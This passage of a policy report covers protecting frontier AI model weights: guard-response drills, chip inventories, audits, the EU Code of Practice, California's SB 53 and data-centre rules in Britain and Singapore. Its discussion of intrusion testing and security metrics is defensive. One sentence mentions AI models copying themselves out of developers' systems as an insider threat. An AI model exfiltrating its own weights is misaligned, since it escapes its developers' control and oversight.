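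Testing produces evidence much faster than waiting for real intrusions. A site that runs one entry test a month has 30 results after two and a half years, each from an actual attempt to get in. The results apply only to intruders about as capable as the testers, so the developer should hire skilled testers and change them regularly.

### What to track between tests

| Measure | How to calculate it | When to worry | How it can mislead |
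|---|---|---|---|
| Response time against remaining delay | Compare the slowest drills with the time intruders would still need after the alarm | Guards take longer than the intruders | An average hides bad nights |
| Share of alarms investigated | Divide the alarms for which someone looked and recorded a cause by all alarms | The share falls, or "unknown" becomes a common cause | Staff can improve it by making sensors less sensitive |
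| Unexplained chip losses | Subtract the chips counted from those that should be there | Any number above zero | Zero means little if nobody opened the boxes |
| People with access | Count everyone the locks and computers would let in, including contractors | The number rises without new work to explain it | People may share badges or passwords |
| Attempts on other routes | Compare suspicious logins, phishing emails and approaches to staff before and after a new control | An increase that lasts | Better detection also raises the number |

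A discrepancy in a chip inventory is easier to interpret than one at a uranium plant. Some uranium sticks to pipes and filters, so plant operators expect small differences between their records and their stock. Chips leave no such residue, so a missing chip means either a clerical error or a loss, and someone should find out which.

A developer would notice displacement through attempts on other routes, but these are the hardest of the measures to interpret. Suppose staff report 12 suspicious approaches in the quarter before the developer builds a new fence and 20 in the quarter after. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, a rise at least that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. If the counts are 24 in the two quarters before and 40 in the two quarters after, that probability falls to about three in 100. Comparing the counts with those from a site that didn't get a fence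 would help rule out other causes, such as a new model that attracted attention everywhere.

### A site that passes its audit

At the invented site described earlier, intruders need another 390 seconds after crossing the fence, or 330 after opening the outer door. The site's written procedure gives guards 300 seconds to respond. The site passes its audit because auditors find the procedure, the guard contract, signed training records and working sensors. On paper, guards have a 0.9 chance of interrupting an intruder.

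The developer then sets off 12 unannounced alarms. The guards take 280 seconds on average in the eight daytime drills but 420 in the four at night, because the night guard has to lock the reception area and wait for a colleague from another building. Guards who take 420 seconds arrive too late even if the fence sensor works, so the chance of interruption at night is zero, and anyone who has watched the site will come then. A monthly report that gave only the average would still look acceptable, because the average for all 12 drills is 327 seconds, just under the 330 that intruders need after opening the outer door.

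A second night guard might cost $150,000 a year. Steel cages around the racks would also restore the 0.9 chance by adding two minutes of delay, but they would leave only 30 seconds to spare after an alarm at the outer door, and a lone guard might still lose the confrontation. The executive should refuse to approve the site until the developer has made one of these changes and repeated the night drills. Until then, the weights can stay at a site that has passed the drills.

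### What the rules require

Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including "non-state external threats" and insiders. The code's definition of non-state external threats closely follows RAND's description of outside attackers in its OC3 tier, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. Its definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, AI models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems, and accidental leaks.

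Many of the chapter's measures correspond to the tests above. Signatories keep a register of every place that stores the weights, regularly inspect sites for unauthorised people and devices, and test the integrity of their staff from time to time. Mock attackers should frequently test both network and physical access. The chapter does not specify how quickly guards must respond. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

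The Code doesn't require security for a developer's model that is less capable than one anyone can download. It doesn't specify how to compare the two if the developer's model is worse overall but better at one dangerous task.

Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how their measures meet the stated goal, together with any available outside security reviews. The AI Office therefore mainly checks documents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is optional because developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act by demanding information, access to a model or the model's recall.

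California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. They may remove details that would weaken their security. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection or provide for inspections, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate.

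| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The AI Office, from the developer's reports | No routine inspections; a state emergency office receives incident reports |
| When a developer must report stolen weights | Within five days of learning of the theft | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury; within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of either |
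| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | An amended report is optional |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, if the Attorney General sues |

The difference in reporting rules matters most for thefts by non-state actors. If a criminal gang copied a model's weights and quietly sold them, an EU signatory would have to report the theft within five days. In California, the theft alone wouldn't trigger the duty to report, even though police and other developers could use the warning before anyone is hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause covers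 only large ones.

American federal rules add little so far. NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres makes recommendations but has no penalties. IAPS wants the Department of Homeland Security to include AI data centres in a forthcoming rule on reporting cyber incidents, or at least create a voluntary system for sharing information about incidents and near misses.

Britain is approaching the problem by regulating data centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would make them an essential service, like energy and water, regulated by Ofcom, the communications regulator. It would cover data centres whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if only the owner uses them. At 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, those thresholds equal roughly 70 and 700 servers, so a smaller site could hold a full copy of a frontier model without falling under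 the bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would require data centres to give a first notice of significant incidents within 24 hours and allow fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It had reached its report stage in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

The British government is also offering operators of "strategic" sites help to connect to the electricity grid sooner if they pass five tests, under the Data Centre Covenant published on 28 October 2026. One test includes sharing information with the government and exceeding baseline cyber security standards. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet defined "strategic". Faster connection could still be a strong incentive, because Microsoft reportedly withdrew from a deal over a £2 billion site after a warning that enough power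 might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres will need a licence under a bill that parliament passed in October. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore.

### Who pays, and for what

A developer pays for guards and locks, directly or through its rent, and passes some of the cost on to customers. If a thief uses the weights to attack a hospital or make a weapon, other people bear most of the harm. IAPS argues that private companies are therefore likely to underinvest in security.

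Suppose that a site faces one serious attempt every ten years, with a 50 per cent chance of success. A theft would cost the developer $200 million and the public $2 billion. An improvement that halves the chance of success prevents 0.025 thefts a year on average, which is worth $5 million a year to the developer and $50 million to the public. If the improvement costs $15 million a year, its total benefit of $55 million far exceeds its cost, but the developer loses $10 million a year by buying it.

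A fine can close this gap only if it is large and likely. If every theft led to a $1 million fine, the improvement would be worth $25,000 more a year to the developer. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is about $1.5 billion. If the Commission imposed that after every theft, the improvement would be worth $37.5 million more a year, which is more than enough to justify buying it. But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the Act's rules, not for being robbed, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. Governments could also pay part of the improvement's cost, or buy AI services only from developers that pass the tests.

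Spending more on one site isn't always the best use of money, even when the public pays. Test results can show where to spend next. If testers got into the building in 2 of 30 attempts but reached the model through a stolen login in 9 of 30, another guard will probably achieve less than better control of logins. The comparison should also include how much harm each route allows. If the stolen logins only let testers ask the model questions, the money may still be better spent on the building. The executive should repeat the comparison after each improvement, since attackers may change routes.

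### Whether governments should require a standard

Critics of mandatory standards have three main objections. Officials take years to write a standard, and by then developers may be using different chips and buildings. Compliance also takes money and engineers' time, and an inspector may insist on a measure that no longer helps. Finally, much of the cost is the same for a company of any size. A $20 million programme would cost a developer that earns $20 billion a year 0.1 per cent of its revenue, but would cost one that earns $500 million 4 per cent, so a safety rule could protect the largest companies from competition.

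There are also reasons to doubt that a standard would work. IAPS, which supports one, acknowledges that foreign attackers often break into high-security government systems. A developer that would otherwise have done more may do only the required minimum.

Supporters can answer some of this through the design of the standard. IAPS proposes starting with current best practice and adding stricter levels later, which would shorten the first delay. It also points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, so waiting would make it harder and more expensive to secure the many data centres developers are building now. A recognised standard would also let a careful developer prove its security to customers, investors and insurers, who currently have to take its word for it.

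The objection about small companies is harder to answer. California's SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties, and the EU Code lets them submit less detailed reports. But a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever its developer earns. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it may then need another law. It would be safer to base the requirements on what a model can do, and to subsidise testing for small developers whose models are dangerous enough to need it.

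Governments can make a standard less likely to become outdated by specifying results instead of equipment. For instance, a rule could require that in at least nine out of ten unannounced night drills, guards arrive before intruders would finish. Each developer could then choose between more guards, stronger doors and a closer guardroom.
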